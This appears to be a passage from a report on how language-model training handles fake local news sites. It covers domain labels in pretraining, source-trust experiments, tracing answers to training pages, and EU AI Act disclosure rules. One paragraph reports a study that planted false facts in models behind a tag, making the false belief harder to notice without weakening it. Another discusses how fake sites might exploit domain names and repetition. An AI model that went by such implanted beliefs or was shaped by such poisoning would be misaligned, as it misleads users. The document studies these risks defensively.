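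Labels can also help a model store facts when much of its training data is useless. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the tokens came from "useful" biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never encountered. The junk cut the useful knowledge the model could store by a factor of 20. Marking every useful biography with the same special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. When the useful biographies had the token and each fact appeared 300 times, the model stored as much as one trained without junk on 100 appearances of each fact.

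The model learned what the token meant without being told, and Allen-Zhu and Li argue that domain names would work in the same way, letting a model learn that Wikipedia is rich in knowledge. However, the data in their experiment was junk because its facts appeared too rarely to be learned, not because they were false. By that standard, a county weekly's only report on a drainage contract is also junk, and a model that learns to favour domains full of often-repeated facts may neglect it.

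The kind of junk made a large difference. Junk that kept repeating the same 1,000 biographies did not harm the model's ability to store useful facts. A template network that repeats similar stories may therefore waste less of a model's capacity than AI content farms that keep producing different ones, although neither experiment used news.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested domain labels on real web pages. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, with labels for the first 90% of training and without them for the last 10%, so that the model would also work on unlabelled text. Its average score on ten benchmarks was 56.7. A model trained without labels scored 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. When the researchers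 skipped the unlabelled stage, the average fell to 50.3.

Two of their other tests matter for small newspapers. In the first, the researchers labeled only the largest domains and marked the rest "unknown". This lost part of the gain even when the labeled domains covered 65% of the documents, so small sites need their own labels. In the second, they replaced each domain with a random string, and the average was again 56.7. The labels seem to help by showing which pages belong together, whatever the site is called.

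Replacing domain names with random strings might also keep fake sites from benefiting from a real newspaper's name. Gao and colleagues found that putting a made-up address, factquizmaster.com, before a question improved the model's answers on common knowledge, so the words in a domain name can affect a model even if the site does not exist. HoustonPost.org, an imitation newspaper in John Mark Dougan's network, could similarly benefit from what a model has learned about the real Houston Post. The researchers did not test deceptive sites, though, or how fine-tuning affects a labelled model.

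Later studies agree that labels can speed up training but disagree about when. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) labelled text with its full web address and needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of 100 billion unlabelled ones. The gain appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the labelled model scored 46.9 and the ordinary one 46.7. They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data, models and test software. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested artificial languages and found that labels can even make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is dealing with when the passage is short, as a one-line question about a county board would be.

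Other information about an article may help a model as much as its web address does. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that a detailed score for educational quality sped up training about as much as the address, and that using both added no benefit. They also suggest that the end of an address gives away part of the text that follows, because it often contains the headline. This makes the next words easier to predict without teaching the model anything about the source.

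Developers have since used labels beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large released model whose developers put labels for content type, language, domain and source before each training example. Their stated aim was efficiency, and no one has yet measured the benefit for local news.

In the closest test, *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news from many countries, with and without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts, and told all the models which country each question was about. The model with 3 billion weights shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of question pairs when trained with labels, and in 21.4% when trained without them. For the model with 1 billion weights, the figures were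 7.8% and 6.0%.

Labels like these might help a model keep Enfield in London apart from Enfield in Connecticut. But London News North appears to have run a Connecticut school story as London news, and labelling the site as British would reinforce that mistake.

### Whether a model learns whom to trust

Labels could replace filtering only if a model learned less from unreliable domains. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), using random strings in place of domain names. In facts about 4,000 famous people, they replaced many of the names with aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. One string marked statements that gave the right person for an alias, and another marked statements that gave the wrong one. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on these statements, along with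 questions and answers that showed which statements were right.

In a second round, the model read new statements marked with the same two strings, but had no questions or answers to check the statements against. It absorbed more from statements marked with the string that had been reliable before. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights and grew with model size.

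This is the best evidence that a model can learn to trust a source. Worryingly, when the reliable string was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether a statement fitted the other evidence. Metric Media's template stories are probably mostly correct, so a label could teach a model to trust the company's occasional misleading political story as well as its reports of petrol prices.

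In one test, the model absorbed more from statements with a string it had never seen than from those with the reliable string, and the researchers could not explain why. If domains worked the same way, a fake newspaper could abandon a distrusted address and start without a disadvantage under a new one. The effect weakened when the model processed more examples at each training step, and developers use very large batches in pretraining. The researchers call their datasets toy data, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real local newspapers.

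When Slocum and colleagues taught models false facts, they put the same tag before every false document and left the tag out of the error calculation, much as Gao and colleagues did with domains. The models brought up the false facts less often in unrelated conversations but believed them about as firmly. The tag had no history of being unreliable, so the experiment did not test whether models learn to distrust unreliable sources. It does show that a tag alone can make a false belief harder to notice without weakening it.

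Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that when 13 open models read conflicting information in their prompts, as models do in live search, they preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. A fake local news site could benefit from both effects, because it looks like a newspaper and its sister sites can repeat its stories.

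Labeling pages instead of deleting them keeps real small outlets in the training data. For now, a developer could sensibly label everything and still remove the fake networks that researchers have already identified.

### Tracing an answer back to a page

If a model repeats a false local story, a developer with the complete training data can search it for the source. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open Olmo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

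The tool uses an index, built in advance, that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other. For each position in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the runs that are long or contain unusual words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. For most web pages, the user can also see the original address.

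An Olmo model might write that "Sofia Delgado of the South Florida Standard" reported on deaths at a state hospital. If the phrase was in the training data, the tool could find the page and its domain within seconds. A researcher could then search for other bylines from the same site and add its domain to a list. The programmer Simon Willison noted in November 2025 that Ai2 had built the tool into its demonstration of Olmo 3.

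Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the same fact from another page or put common words together by itself. Missed matches are a more serious problem for AI-written local news, because a model may repeat a story in words or numbers that no page contains, as happened in the bushfire experiment.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this problem in software by testing OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. On a 100-point measure of how high the right document ranks, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than the researchers' preferred method for passages longer than 15 tokens. An AI rewrite of a council story changes far more than the names,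 so its source may be even harder to trace.

Influence functions estimate how much a training document shaped a particular answer by comparing the changes that training on each would make to the model's weights, so the two don't need matching words. Liu and colleagues consider them to require too much computation for trillions of tokens, but researchers can apply them to a smaller selection. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that used them to look for the origins of a model's social reasoning. Researchers could use the same approach to compare the influence of a county's real and fake newspapers, though no one appears to have tried it.

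Tracing a model's answers back to its training data does not hurt small outlets, and could even show which of their articles the model relies on. But tracing happens after training, so finding a bad page does not remove what the model learned from it. Outsiders also cannot trace the answers of ChatGPT or Gemini, because OpenAI and Google do not release their training data.

### What European rules reveal

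The EU's AI Act requires two kinds of disclosure that are relevant to fake local news. AI companies must now build machine-readable marks into AI-written text, even if their systems are old. Since August 2026, publishers must also tell readers when AI wrote a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

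An invented editor cannot take responsibility for articles, so a European version of the South Florida Standard should not qualify for the exemption. But a crawler can't determine whether an editor exists. A missing notice is little help in telling real sites from fake ones, because a real weekly that checks its AI-assisted articles is allowed to publish them without a notice, and a fake one may break the rule. The law also won't cover most American sites written for American readers.

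The other duty requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

A company filling in the template is asked to name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Even a small local site could make this list, because most domains contribute very little. In Gao and colleagues' data, the top 0.2% of domains had more than about 1,000 documents each, and the top 2% had more than about 100. If that pattern continues down the ranking, a domain needs only about 20 documents to reach the top 10%.

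Twenty documents of average length in Olmo's training data total about 30,000 tokens. A Metric Media site would need about 165 of its short stories to reach that. An average pink slime outlet published roughly 7,000 stories in under three years. The South Florida Standard might need 50 articles of 600 tokens. The Kalamazoo Beacon, with 16 stories, would fall short. This is a rough estimate based on one filtered corpus, but it suggests that the list could include many fake local sites if the company's crawler had collected enough of their pages.

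Even then, the list would be long and would not identify the fake sites. Researchers would have to compare it with NELA-PS or NewsGuard's lists to find them, and they still would not know which pages survived the filters. The list also covers only sites that the company scraped itself or had others scrape for it, so a developer who used Common Crawl's public archive can name the archive instead of the sites in it.

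Smaller companies, the developers that worry the DFRLab most, have to name only the top 5% of the domains they scrape or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If one of them scraped as many domains as Common Crawl did in November 2025, it would name 1,000 out of 36.8 million, far too few to include a town newspaper, real or fake.
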